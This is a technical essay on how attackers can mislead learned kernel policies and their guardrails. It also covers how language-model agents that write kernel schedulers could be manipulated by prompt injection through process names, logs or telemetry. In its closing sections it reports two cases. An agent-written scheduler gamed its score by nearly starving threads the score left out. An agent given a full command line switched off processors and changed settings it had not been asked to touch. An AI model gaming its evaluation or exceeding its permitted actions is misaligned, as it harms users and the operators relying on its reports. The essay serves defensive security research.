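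Checks that smooth measurements over time can also miss problems. SOL's last safeguard against wasted power uses the 90th percentile of the processor's useful work over the past 100 seconds, which is the level that activity exceeds a tenth of the time. It disables the higher speed only if that level is low. A virtual machine that works hard for 11 seconds in every 100 would therefore not trigger the safeguard, though the model's own accuracy check might still catch the waste.

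### How an average hides a victim

The LinnOS guardrail uses one rate for the whole drive. Suppose a victim makes 4% of all requests and the model misdirects every one of them, while its error rate for everyone else is 0.5%. If the rate covers all requests, it is

0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 0.5% = 4.48%,

which passes. Out of 10,000 reads a second, the victim sends 400 and all of them go to a slow drive. The other programs send 9,600 and lose only 48. The monitor adds these up to 448 errors, fewer than the 500 it allows.

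If the others have that error rate, the check can miss any victim that makes up to about 4.5% of the requests. An attacker can hide a victim that makes more by adding easily predicted requests of its own. If the victim made 10% of the requests, the overall error rate would be 10.45%, and the attacker would have to add 10,900 correctly predicted reads a second to bring it down to 5%.

False submits do limited harm, but a hidden victim could suffer much more in memory management. Saxena and colleagues give as an example the rule that page faults should take less than 2 milliseconds on average over every 10 seconds. If 1% of the page faults belong to a victim and take 100 milliseconds each, while the rest take 0.5, the average is

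0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 1.5 milliseconds.

The victim waits 200 times as long as everyone else, and the guardrail has no reason to act.

Averages over time have the same weakness. If the model misdirects every read during 40 milliseconds of each second and has an error rate of 0.5% otherwise, its average error rate for an even flow of requests is again 4.48%. A program that does all its reading in those 40 milliseconds would get no benefit from the model.

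### Tripping a check on purpose

An attacker may want to trigger the check, because switching off a shared model deprives everyone of its benefits. Suppose a drive handles 1,000 reads a second, and five of them are false submits, meaning reads that the model wrongly accepts. If the attacker adds 48 more false submits, the rate rises to 53 ÷ 1,048, or 5.06%, and the monitor switches the model off. Causing that many might be difficult, but the attacker would need to do it for only one second, and the published rule has no step that switches the model back on.

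The fallback is supposed to be safe, so in most cases the machine would return to ordinary performance. For LinnOS, that could still mean much slower reads. Tightening the limit automatically could make the attack easier, because a program could send only easy requests while the system was choosing the limit, making it too strict for normal traffic.

Linux's existing check for stalled tasks has the same weakness, because the kernel removes a custom scheduler if a single task stalls. In the original patch, Heo set the longest permitted wait to 30 seconds. The check protects the machine from a broken scheduler, whether learned or hand-written, but an attacker who stalls one task can change the scheduling of every program.

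For Venus, the scheduler that protects a security log, the fallback could help an attacker. If an attacker managed to shut out its primary queue, Linux would remove Venus after 30 seconds. The attacker could then flood the log under the default scheduler to hide their actions. Nobody has tried this, and an administrator might notice the error message. Still, the risk is a reason to choose a fallback that protects the same thing as the learned policy, such as the version of Venus with simple thresholds.

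### Provoked retraining and misplaced blame

Saxena and colleagues warn that attackers could deliberately provoke retraining, and MANTA gives an idea of how much computing time this could take. Building one of its models takes between 455 and 883 seconds, not counting the time to record the application's behaviour. MANTA's operators decide when to rebuild a model, so an ordinary process cannot start a rebuild directly. If a guardrail made that decision automatically, an attacker who failed the check each time a new model was ready could force up to 190 rebuilds a day. MANTA trains on a separate machine, so the rebuilds would not slow users' programs, but the operator would still have to pay for the computing time.

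The obvious remedy is to limit retraining, for example to once a day. Each user would need a separate limit, because an attacker could use up a shared one in the morning, and a victim whose workload changed at noon would then have to wait until the next day for a suitable model.

Retraining can also weaken the check that triggered it. Suppose the training data contain no request slower than 5 milliseconds, so the check flags an attacker's 20-millisecond requests. If the system retrains on data that include those requests, 20 milliseconds becomes part of the normal range and the check stops flagging them. The attacker can then move on to slower requests.

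If a guardrail works by deprioritising tasks, an attacker could use it to harm other programs. Suppose memory is short and the kernel penalises the process that uses the most. A victim's database holds 40% of memory, and an attacker runs ten processes with 5% each. The attacker holds more in total, but the kernel penalises the database. If the kernel instead picks the task with the lowest priority, as Saxena and colleagues suggest, the attacker can run at normal priority so that the penalty falls on a lower-priority task, such as another user's overnight backup. If the kernel added up memory use by user or control group, it would count the ten processes as one consumer.

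Guardrails can also interfere with each other. The slides by Saxena and colleagues give an example in which the kernel slows down kswapd, the background thread that frees memory, to reduce the load on the disk. An attacker could exploit this by keeping the disk busy while filling memory. The kernel would free memory more slowly, processes would wait longer for new pages, and the system might then violate a guardrail on page faults. Saxena and colleagues warn that several guardrails could make a system alternate between violations in this way, even without an attacker.

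### A separate check for each process

If the kernel calculates the victim's false-submit rate separately, an average can't hide it. In the example above, that rate is 100%, so a separate check would catch the problem within a second. The kernel could then stop using predictions for the victim's reads and keep using them for everyone else's. In LinnOS, an attacker would gain nothing by triggering the check on purpose, because the kernel would stop using predictions only for the attacker's own reads.

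Monitors with this scope already exist for security rules. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents BPFence, which can apply a rule to a single process or control group. Keeping per-process counters should take little processor time or memory. Looking up an entry in Bogdan's table takes 21 nanoseconds. If a per-process counter takes about as long, it would use 0.27 milliseconds of processor time per second on LinnOS's busiest test workload, which has 13,000 requests a second. That is less than 0.03% of one core. Two eight-byte counters for each of 500 processes take up 8 KB.

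False alarms are a bigger cost. Suppose the model is wrong about 2% of a process's reads, well within the limit, and the process makes ten reads a second. A single error puts its rate at 10%. The chance of at least one error in a given second is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%,

so with 500 such processes, about 90 would fail the check every second. If the kernel waits for 100 reads, the chance of exceeding 5% falls to about 1.5%, but a real problem can then go unnoticed for ten seconds. With 1,000 reads false alarms almost disappear, and the delay grows to 100 seconds. Many programs end sooner than that. Checking control groups instead of processes would give the kernel more data for each decision.

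Linux's check for stalled tasks avoids the problem by testing each task's longest wait instead of an average. The example message in Heo's patch includes the name of the task, a program that passes messages between other programs, and the time it had failed to run, 6.478 seconds. A limit on the longest wait needs no large sample and doesn't let other tasks' short waits hide one task's long wait, but it has to be strict to be useful. A misled scheduler that ran a victim for 5 milliseconds every 29 seconds would satisfy the 30-second limit while giving the victim less than 0.02% of a core. The 100-millisecond limit that Saxena and colleagues give as an example would guarantee far more, though a heavily loaded machine might exceed it without an attack.

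Switching off a learned policy for one process is also harder in scheduling than in storage, because tasks on the same core compete directly. Linux can run some tasks under a custom scheduler and the rest under the default one, but the default scheduler's tasks then take precedence, according to the Linux kernel documentation. If a guardrail moved each badly treated process back to the default scheduler, an attacker could get the model to treat the attacker's process badly and so gain priority over the processes still under the learned policy.

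## Can a learned policy be built so that bad data does little harm?

Guardrails act only after a learned policy has started to do badly, but designers can also limit the damage in advance. They can restrict what the model may decide, use an algorithm with a proven limit on how badly it can perform, prove that the trained model obeys certain rules, or control what enters the training data. Researchers have tried these methods mostly on networks, recorded cache requests and web servers. No one has published a test of any of them against an attack on a learned policy in a running kernel.

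### Limiting what the model may decide

A limit on the model's output holds however an attacker misleads the model. Orca, the learned congestion controller from 2020, has such a limit on how far it can adjust the window that Cubic proposes. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, give the formula:

window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window,

where *a* is the neural network's output, between −1 and 1. If Cubic proposes 100 packets, Orca must choose between 25 and 400.

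This rules out an extreme decision but not a long run of bad ones. In one test on an emulated link, with no attacker, the queue was short and Cubic kept raising the window above 100 packets, but Orca kept cutting it to below 50. The connection left much of the link unused for a long time. Errors can also multiply if Cubic continues from the window Orca set, since two decisions at the lower limit would leave a sixteenth of the original window.

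A narrower range would reduce both the harm and the benefit. If *a* had to stay between −0.25 and 0.25, a misled network could cut the window by at most 29% at each step. But if the link's capacity suddenly quadrupled, a well-trained network would need four steps to catch up instead of one.

Another kind of limit guarantees each user a minimum, as Equilibria does for fast memory. *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for network queues that works with any controller, including a hostile one. In each short interval, the controller proposes how much data each queue may send. A separate program finds the closest set of amounts that satisfies the administrator's rules, and the system applies only those amounts. Suppose a link can send 100 KB per interval and a misled model proposes 95 KB for an attacker and 5 KB for a victim.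 If the victim is guaranteed at least 30%, the closest permitted division is 70 KB for the attacker and 30 KB for the victim.

The rules can also limit the length of a queue. In each interval, the system must then remove at least

current queue + largest possible arrivals − longest permitted queue.

With 60 KB waiting, up to 50 KB arriving and a limit of 80 KB, it must remove 30 KB. But dropping packets counts as removing them, so only the guaranteed minimum ensures that the victim's data is sent.

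Bilal and colleagues tested a controller designed to starve some queues. Without the correction step, it caused very long delays and a sharp loss of throughput. With it, delays fell and throughput recovered, while well-behaved controllers performed about as well as before. The correction took an average of 37 microseconds of a one-millisecond interval for 128 queues, and 335 microseconds for 512 queues. The tests ran in a Python simulation that left out the details of Linux's packet scheduling.

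The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including one that an attacker may be able to break, which is that arriving traffic stays within a declared limit. If traffic exceeds the limit, the system records a breach and the guarantee no longer applies for that interval. An administrator can enforce a fixed limit where traffic enters. Where there is no such limit, Bilal and colleagues suggest estimating one from recent traffic, for instance by taking the level that 99% of intervals stay below and adding a margin. An attacker could raise that estimate by sending bursts in slightly more than 1% of intervals. The correction step would then try to clear more of the attacker's queue each time, leaving less service for queues without a guaranteed minimum.

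### Caching with a proven worst case

For page eviction, theorists have found a way to use predictions without depending on them. They measure an algorithm by its competitive ratio. An algorithm has a competitive ratio of *c* if, on every sequence of requests, it misses at most *c* times as often as an ideal policy that knows the future.

In *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018) first showed that an algorithm that simply trusts its predictions has no such limit. For example, a cache might hold two pages while programs request page A once, then pages B and C alternately 50 times each, and then repeat the pattern. If the model wrongly predicts that A will be requested again almost immediately, the algorithm keeps A and uses the one remaining place for B and C in turn. It misses 100 times per round, while the ideal policy misses twice. Yet the model's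 predictions are off by only one position on average, because nearly all of them are correct. An attacker who owned page A would only need to mislead the model about that page.

The Predictive Marker algorithm works in phases. It marks each page that a program requests and never evicts a marked page. When all pages in the cache are marked and another miss occurs, it removes the marks and starts a new phase. If a program requests a page that no program used in the previous phase, the algorithm evicts the unmarked page whose next use is predicted to be furthest away. If a program soon requests the evicted page again, loading it evicts another page, which may also be the wrong choice, so mistakes can form a chain. Once a chain reaches a certain length, the algorithm ignores the predictions and evicts unmarked pages at random.

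The expected number of misses is at most

min(2 + 2√(5E), 4H) × the ideal policy's misses.

Here *E* is the total error of the predictions, counted in positions in the request sequence, divided by the number of misses under the ideal policy. For a cache of *k* pages, *H* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*, which grows slowly. With 100 pages *H* is about 5.2, and with a million pages, or about 4 GB, it is about 14.4.

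The second term does not contain *E*, so it holds however wrong the predictions are. Predictions can add at most about *H* evictions to a chain before the algorithm stops using them. Random choices then add at most *H* more on average, because a random choice is fairly likely to evict a page that no program will use until late in the phase, if at all. This limits each chain to 2*H* evictions on average. Each chain starts with a page that is new to the phase, and even the ideal policy has at least one miss for every two such pages, so comparing the algorithm with the ideal policy doubles the limit to 4*H*.

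*Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with a method called GUARD. GUARD follows the predictions until a program requests a page that was evicted earlier in the same phase, which suggests that a prediction was wrong. It then protects that page until the next phase and evicts a random page that no program has used in the current phase. This adds a small, constant amount of work per request.

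| Algorithm | Ratio with perfect predictions | Worst-case ratio | Worst case, 100 pages | Worst case, 1 million pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every prediction | 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Predictive Marker | At most 2 | 4H | 20.7 | 57.6 |
| GUARD | 1 | 2H + 2 | 12.4 | 30.8 |
| Marker, which uses no predictions | Does not apply | 2H − 1 | 9.4 | 27.8 |

GUARD's worst-case ratio is only three higher than that of Marker, the older algorithm on which Predictive Marker builds, so using predictions this way adds little risk. But the limits are loose, since 31 times the ideal number of misses would make most programs unusable. Ordinary results are much better. With a weak predictor and recorded check-ins from a social network, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii measured ratios of 2.05 for trusting every prediction, 1.28 for "least recently used" and 1.27 for Predictive Marker. The version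 they tested never switched to random eviction, so its guarantee was weaker, with a worst-case ratio of *k*.

The stronger guarantee may also fail against an attacker who can time memory accesses. The proof assumes that the sequence of requests does not depend on the algorithm's random choices, but a process that can detect which pages the kernel has evicted can choose its next requests accordingly. Predictive Marker still has a worst-case ratio of *k* against such an attacker, though with a million pages that limit is too high to be useful.

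More importantly for the eviction attack, the bound limits the total number of misses, not each program's share. Suppose the ideal policy would have 1,000 misses, 990 for the attacker and 10 for the victim, and a misled policy has 2,000, still with 990 for the attacker. The overall ratio is 2, well within the guarantee, but the victim has 1,010 misses, 101 times as many as under the ideal policy. The attacker can also raise the number of misses the bound allows by reading new pages, because no policy can avoid a miss the first time a page is read. Protecting the victim requires a separate guarantee, such as reserved memory.

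A kernel would also have trouble running these algorithms exactly as the proofs require, because the algorithms must track every request. LearnedCache tracks only a sample of page accesses, so it might treat a page that a program has just used as unused.

### Proving that a model obeys a rule

Canopy, the congestion controller that builds on Orca, uses formal verification during training. Yang and colleagues released the first version in 2024 as C3 and ran it on a modified Linux kernel. *Canopy*, the paper on the current version, calls the method "quantitative certification". The numbers below come from the first version.

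The designer writes down a rule for the controller. Under one rule in the experiments, the controller must not enlarge the window if recent queueing delays have all been long, or shrink it if they have all been short. Under another, an error of up to 5% in the measured delay may change the window by at most 1%.

To check a rule for a whole range of inputs, the verifier passes intervals through the neural network instead of single numbers. Suppose a very simple network computes 2x − 3y, with *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3. The output must then lie between

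2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9.

If the rule forbids negative outputs, 90% of this interval complies. A conventional verifier would report only that the proof had failed. The one in C3 gives a score of 0.9, which tells the training program how close the network is to passing. The training reward is then

0.75 × Orca's usual reward + 0.25 × the verifier's score.

In a network with several layers, the calculated interval is usually wider than the true range of outputs, so the check may fail a network that follows the rule, but it never passes one that breaks it. To tighten the intervals, Yang and colleagues divided the range of delays into five slices for training and 50 for testing.

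C3's controller can be proved to obey the rules only some of the time. It passed the check for all 50 slices in 50% to 66% of time steps for the rule on long delays, and in 62% to 71% for the rule on short ones. Orca's rates were between about a half and a sixth of these. For the rule on measurement errors, C3 passed in 44% to 70% of steps and Orca in fewer than 5%. When Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the measured delay, Orca's use of bandwidth fell by up to 18%, while C3's fell by at most 2%.

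C3 trained on the rule about delays had much shorter delays than Orca, but on links with large buffers and very variable bandwidth it used 7.5% less of the available bandwidth. Tripling the weight of the verifier's score shortened delays by another 42% and lowered bandwidth use by a further 10%. Verification also slowed training to about a fifth of its normal speed.

Each successful check proves a result for every delay in the stated range, but only at one moment and with the other inputs, such as throughput and packet loss, at their measured values. If an attacker changes those inputs too, or distorts the delay by more than 5%, the proof no longer applies. Canopy may still perform well without it, as it did in a test where an adversary falsified the shortest round-trip time by up to 50%.

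The proof also doesn't cover a sequence of decisions, because the verifier has no model of how the network reacts to them. Errors that each enlarge the window by 1% would double it after 70 steps if nothing corrected them. To rule this out, the designer would have to model the network, and the proof would then depend on that model's accuracy.

Even a perfect proof that the controller follows its rule would not help when the data is accurate but an attacker has caused the conditions it measures. If an attacker fills the queue, the measured delay is correct, and the rule keeps the controller from enlarging the victim's window.

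The LDOS team has used similar methods for controllers of cloud services, according to SIGOPS. A proof applies to one set of weights, so a model that learns online would need a new proof after every update. The approach is therefore better suited to offline retraining, which LDOS plans to use.

### Protecting the training data

The LDOS team wants learned policies because hand-written rules contain assumptions about programs and hardware that eventually stop being true. A learned policy is supposed to adapt, but protecting its training data makes adapting harder, because a legitimate change in programs or hardware often begins as an attack does, with a few unusual samples from one source.

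The simplest protection is to freeze the model's parameters after offline training, but the model then can't adapt until somebody retrains it. Some researchers are moving toward online learning instead. Pappone, Sacco and Esposito object in *Mutant* that learned congestion controllers depend on extensive training and specific network configurations, and they propose one that learns while in use.

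If the model does learn from live processes, the kernel can limit each user's share of the samples. In the earlier running-average example, an attacker who supplied 90% of the observations raised the estimated request time from 2 to 18.2 milliseconds. With a limit of 5%, the estimate would be

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 milliseconds.

The attacker could still raise the estimate to 11.9 milliseconds by making requests that take 200 milliseconds, so the kernel should also limit the values. If the kernel counted anything above 10 milliseconds as 10, the estimate could not exceed 2.4. The limit on samples must apply to users or control groups, not to processes. It also affects honest users. If one database makes 80% of all requests, the limit makes the model learn mostly from programs that seldom use the disk. A 5% limit also requires at least 20 users.

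The kernel can also discard the most extreme samples. Suppose it drops the slowest 10% and the fastest 10% of requests before taking the average. If the attacker makes 5% of requests, the kernel drops all of them and the estimate stays at 2 milliseconds. If the attacker makes 30%, two-thirds of the attacker's requests survive and make up a quarter of what is left, so the estimate rises to 6.5 milliseconds. Trimming therefore works only if most of the data is good and the kernel knows roughly how much is bad. *WAPP* (2026) makes the same objection to TRIM, an established trimming method.

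Trimming would also be a poor choice for a disk predictor like LinnOS. On some drives only 1% of reads are slow, so dropping the slowest 10% would remove every slow read, and those are the ones LinnOS has to learn to predict.

The kernel could instead filter samples by how trustworthy their source seems. WAPP tests this for firewalls that protect websites. Its system learns from live traffic what normal input looks like for each field of a web form, and blocks everything else. Without a filter, protection for a username field with 990 legitimate training requests became noticeably worse when 0.2% of the traffic was malicious (about two requests) and broke down at 0.5% (about five).

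The filter combines seven signals, including whether an existing firewall rule flagged the request, whether the website accepted it, how many different sources sent similar input, and over how long. On a dataset with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned training requests, the filter raised the resilience score from 53% to 90%, compared with 62% for an older method. The score combines the share of attacks that get through and the share of learned rules that accept at least one attack. A score of 90% only just meets WAPP's own definition of resilient.

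These numbers do not apply directly to kernels, because a handful of bad examples can corrupt a list of acceptable inputs, while a model that averages thousands of measurements needs more. A kernel could still use some of the same signals, for example by giving more weight to patterns that several users have produced over several days. This would delay learning about any new program that only one person uses. The kernel would also have no equivalent of a flagged request, because poisoned kernel data consists mostly of accurate measurements of permitted behaviour.

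Differential privacy limits one user's influence mathematically. A training method has this property if, for any two datasets that differ only in one user's data, and for any set of possible models,

P(result with the user's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

where P is the probability that training produces a model in that set. The smaller ε is, the less any user can change. If a harmful model would result 1% of the time without the attacker, and ε is 0.5, the attacker can raise the chance to at most 1.65%. But an attacker with ten accounts can multiply the chance by up to e⁵, or 148, so the limit no longer means much.

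Differentially private training limits each user's contribution and adds random noise. Suppose the kernel averages one value from each user, between 0 and 10 milliseconds. With 100 users, one person can move the average by at most 0.1 milliseconds, and the usual method for ε = 0.5 adds noise of about 0.2 milliseconds. With five users, one person can move it by 2 milliseconds, and the noise rises to about 4, twice the 2 milliseconds the kernel is trying to measure. The method might therefore suit a server with many customers but not a laptop.

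In 2021, Qiu and colleagues suggested using differential privacy in learned kernel policies to prevent leaks between applications, rather than poisoning. The kernel would keep a "privacy budget" and subtract from it each time a policy used data from users. If training drew on the same budget, the model would have to stop learning from those users once the budget ran out.

A kernel could also combine a frozen model with a small online correction, much as Orca adjusts Cubic. Suppose the frozen model estimates that a disk request will take 2 milliseconds. The kernel then multiplies this estimate by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that it learns from current requests, so poisoning cannot push the estimate above 4 milliseconds. But if the drive wears out and requests really do take 20 milliseconds, the estimate still cannot exceed 4 milliseconds until engineers retrain the model.

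## What changes when a language model writes or selects the kernel's policies?

The learned policies described so far use a trained model to make predictions while the machine runs. In another design, which spread in 2025 and 2026, an agent (a language model that can use software tools and work in several steps) studies the workload from outside the kernel. The agent then writes a policy as ordinary code, or tunes or selects an existing one, and the kernel checks the code and runs it. SIGOPS points out that with such code, the kernel doesn't have to run a model for each decision. Engineers can also read the code, unlike a neural network's weights. But the agent still learns about the workload from data that users can influence, and some of that data is text.

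### Six systems

*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes PolicySmith, a system that searches for good rules by trial and error. In each round, a language model writes 25 rules for evicting items from a web cache, and a simulator scores them on a recorded workload. The two best rules so far become examples for the next round. After 20 rounds, the best rule matched or beat all the conventional rules tested on that recording. Eight searches cost about $7 in model fees.

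*Towards Agentic OS* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes SchedCP, a system in which language-model agents choose or write the processor scheduler for a live Linux machine. One agent works out what the workload needs, and others plan, install and evaluate a scheduler through sched_ext. By selecting among existing schedulers, the agents made a large compilation job run 1.79 times as fast as under Linux's default. For a set of batch jobs, they wrote a new scheduler that cut average latency by 20%.

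MorphSched (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2026) writes a complete scheduler for each combination of machine, main program and background load. It measures the programs under the default scheduler to set a target, then revises the new scheduler until it meets the target or the search ends. Across 120 combinations, the main program's performance improved by 26.5% on average.

Polymorph, also from November 2026, calls an agent only once. The agent writes a scheduler with adjustable settings. It also writes a tuner, a small conventional program that chooses among three combinations of those settings every two seconds. According to the paper, performance across six workloads averaged 2.75 times that of Linux's default scheduler, compared with 2.27 times for the best fixed sched_ext policy. The agent had used four of these workloads to design the scheduler. On the two it had not used, performance was 2.19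 times that of the default scheduler, and the fixed policies did about as well.

TuxBot (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to adjust up to 41 Linux settings while the machine runs. A fast model acts every few seconds, and a slower one revises the strategy. Once it settled, performance averaged 72.5% above the default.

IntentOS, described in *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), goes further by letting programs make requests to the kernel in plain language. A language model outside the kernel turns each request into a sequence of kernel operations, which the kernel runs and stores for reuse.

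The papers on PolicySmith, SchedCP, MorphSched and Polymorph contain no threat model for malicious workloads and no tests against them. Zheng and colleagues do design their system to guard against an agent that might be careless. Wang and colleagues name malicious users as a risk but do not test an attack. The attacks discussed below on these six systems are therefore inferences from the published designs.

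### What reaches the language model

| System | Data about the workload | How a user can shape it | Can a user's text reach the language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicySmith | Scores from replaying recorded requests | Make requests during the recording | Not in the published design |
| SchedCP | Process names, commands, profiling results and files, which could include logs or source code | Choose names, arguments and file contents, or change a program's behaviour | Yes |
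| MorphSched | Speed measurements, processor and cache statistics, program names | Change a program's behaviour or name | Possibly, through names |
| Polymorph | Test runs when the agent writes the policy, then counters that only the tuner reads | Change a program's behaviour | Not while the policy is in use |
| TuxBot | Performance counters, the application's own measurements, notes on earlier runs | Change a program's behaviour or report false measurements | Probably little, since most of the data is numerical |
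| IntentOS | Plain-language requests and kernel measurements | Write a request | Yes, by design |

A user's program can exploit this data by behaving in a way that misrepresents the workload, as in the attacks on learned models, or by supplying text that the agent mistakes for an instruction.

### Behaviour that misrepresents the workload

Polymorph's scheduler is the easiest to analyse because its tuner relies on two numbers. One is how many processors are busy. The other is

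processor time per wakeup = busy processors ÷ wakeups per second,

where a wakeup is a task becoming ready to run after sleeping. If the processors are at least 99% busy and each wakeup brings 400 microseconds of work or more, the tuner assumes heavy computation and gives tasks long turns of 20 milliseconds. If each wakeup brings less, it assumes that short requests are competing with heavy work, and lets newly woken tasks move ahead of up to 16 milliseconds of waiting work.

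The tests used 11 processor threads. When all are busy, the boundary between the two settings is

11 ÷ 0.0004 = 27,500 wakeups per second.

Suppose a database causes 15,000 wakeups a second and leaves the processors partly idle. An attacker who can run programs on the same processors fills them with constant computation. Each wakeup now appears to bring 11 ÷ 15,000 seconds, or 733 microseconds, of work, so the tuner chooses long turns and the database waits behind the attacker. In the paper's test of a database running alongside batch work, 1% of requests took longer than 4.4 seconds with long turns, compared with 4.3 milliseconds under the better setting. A less busy database might suffer less. But if the delay makes the database wake less often, the tuner's estimate rises further and the tuner keeps choosing long turns.

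An attacker could also push the tuner the other way by starting many threads that repeatedly wake, run briefly and sleep again. Above 27,500 wakeups a second, the tuner would favour newly woken tasks, including the attacker's. On the paper's computing workload, that setting reduced batch throughput by 69% compared with long turns. However, the policy limits how far a woken task can move ahead in the queue, so no task waits forever.

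These attacks exploit thresholds that the language model had already set, so the attacker needs no access to the model. A hand-written tuner with the same thresholds would have the same weakness.

An attacker could cheat MorphSched's generated code more directly, by renaming a program. In one test, the scheduler identified the database Redis by its process name, *redis-server*, and gave it a small priority bonus whenever it woke. It also identified the background program by name, and held it back while Redis was active. Redis's 99th-percentile response time fell by 22.8%, and the background program kept 89.2% of its throughput. But a Linux user can give almost any program the name *redis-server*, and unless something else restricts the match, that program would get the bonus too. Checking the user account or control group as well as the name would fix this.

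Generated rules for caches can be just as easy to exploit. One rule that PolicySmith found adds 20 points to an item's score for each access and subtracts one point for every 300 units of time since the last access. Ten quick accesses therefore offset 60,000 units of time without an access, ignoring the rule's other terms. An attacker who obtained the code could work this out in minutes, but so could a reviewer, who could then cap the number of accesses that count.

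An attacker can poison a new policy if the system writes it from recordings of live programs. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that the monitoring behind guardrails could trigger a new policy search whenever conditions change. An attacker could then trigger the search and supply part of the recording it uses. *Polymorph* reports that a similar search, run for comparison, produced cache rules full of fixed numbers that seemed to suit only the recording used to test them. If an attacker supplied part of that recording, the search might produce numbers that favor the attacker.

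TuxBot has two other possible weaknesses. First, if an application can report its own response time, the tuner may use that figure, which could be false. By contrast, with the learned policies discussed earlier, the kernel measured outcomes itself. Second, TuxBot stores records of past sessions, retrieves the three most similar to a new session and has a language model summarise them as advice. If customers shared this memory, an attacker could run several sessions that resembled a victim's, so that all three retrieved records were bad examples. New measurements override old advice, which would limit the damage, and TuxBot currently tunes for only one application at a time.

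An attacker could also waste the operator's money. SchedCP can start automatically whenever someone deploys an application in a container. In the tests, analysing a workload cost $0.15 and writing a scheduler cost $0.45, so 1,000 deployments that each required a new scheduler would cost $600. A limit per customer would prevent this.

### Text that looks like an instruction

In prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that a language model will read, hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. A neural network that receives only numbers does not have this weakness. *Ring-0 by Default*, a study of coding agents by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), explains that language models have it because the operator's instructions, the user's request, file contents and tool output all reach one model, which "cannot tell them apart".

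SchedCP is the most exposed of the scheduling systems because its agent first reads process names and commands and may then read files. Ordinary users control all of these for their own programs. An attacker might word them so that the agent describes a program as urgent or overlooks a competing one. Zheng and colleagues do not test whether this would work.

The nearest demonstration concerns agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems, not ones that write or select kernel policies. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, showed that manipulated telemetry, meaning logs and measurements from running systems, could mislead these agents. A misled agent might replace a software package with an older, vulnerable version, according to Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025). These results do not show that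 the same methods would change a kernel's scheduler, because the agents had different tools and tasks.

Accurate logging does not prevent such attacks. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) explains that a log that records exactly what a user typed also passes that text to any language model that reads the log. The defence therefore has to change what the model receives. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that filtering telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks on system-management agents without harming their normal performance. A scheduler's designer could go further and replace names and commands with numerical identifiers, but the agent would then lose useful information, since it can infer a lot about what a database needs from the database's name.

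Restricting an agent's actions helps, but an attacker can still influence which of the permitted actions it chooses. TuxBot's agent can only propose values for approved settings, and a conventional program checks them. This precaution is sensible because when Liargkovas and colleagues gave an agent a full command line, it switched off processors and changed unrelated settings without any attacker involved. But an agent limited to approved settings could still choose a value that harms a particular program. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies this kind of attack on security software, where the model can only label events, summarise them or recommend a response. Even with those limits, a misleading label can delay the response to a break-in.

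IntentOS accepts text from every program, but its kernel checks permissions before each operation, as it does for ordinary system calls, so a program that misled the model with its own request should gain no new rights. It also keeps a separate session for each process, which should keep one program's text out of another's request. These protections matter even without an attacker, because the model's plans were correct only 98.4% of the time on average in a test of 31 requests.

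### What the code verifier checks

Before Linux loads an eBPF policy, its verifier checks, among other things, that the code will access only memory it is allowed to, finish running and release any locks it takes. These checks apply whatever led the agent to write the code, so a prompt injection would not by itself let an attacker read the kernel's memory.

A policy can pass the verifier and still perform badly. Dwivedula and colleagues used a language model to generate 100 congestion controllers, of which 63 passed on the first attempt and another 19 passed after the model received the error messages. On a test link, the accepted controllers used from 23% to 98% of the available bandwidth. In a sample of 69 MorphSched attempts, 12 failed to compile or pass verification, and 33 others ran but missed their performance target.

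The verifier also does not check fairness. A scheduler could always put one user's tasks first without containing any unsafe code. sched_ext's check for stalled tasks would remove the scheduler only if another task waited too long.

*Polymorph* reports an example of this gap on a running Linux kernel, without an attacker. For comparison, a separate agent wrote a scheduler to maximize the average improvement on the four test workloads. In one workload, batch tasks shared the processors with threads that worked briefly and then slept, but the score counted only the batch tasks. The scheduler raised the score by nearly stopping the other threads. It beat Polymorph on the four workloads it was designed for, with a 3.95-fold improvement against 3.08. An attacker might get the same result by persuading the agent that a victim's work doesn't matter, or by getting that work left out of the score.

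SchedCP adds two stages after the kernel's verifier. One analyses the scheduler's code for starvation and unfairness, and the other runs it in a small virtual machine. SchedCP then deploys the scheduler cautiously and reverts it if performance drops. These are the right kind of checks, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how many unfair schedulers they catch. A test in a virtual machine can also miss harm that appears only when a particular victim is running.

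MorphSched makes fairness part of the target. It accepts a scheduler only if the main program improves enough and

background throughput ≥ ρ × background throughput under Linux's default,

where ρ is the share that the background work must keep. The goal in one example was 85%. This directly prevents the agent from improving one program by stopping all the others. But a total can hide a victim, just as an average can in a guardrail: a scheduler could stop one of ten equally busy background programs completely and still keep 90% of the throughput. Zhang and colleagues tested at most one background program at a time and leave machines shared by several customers to future work. They also say that production use would need stronger code analysis, longer stress tests and guardrails suited to the particular system.
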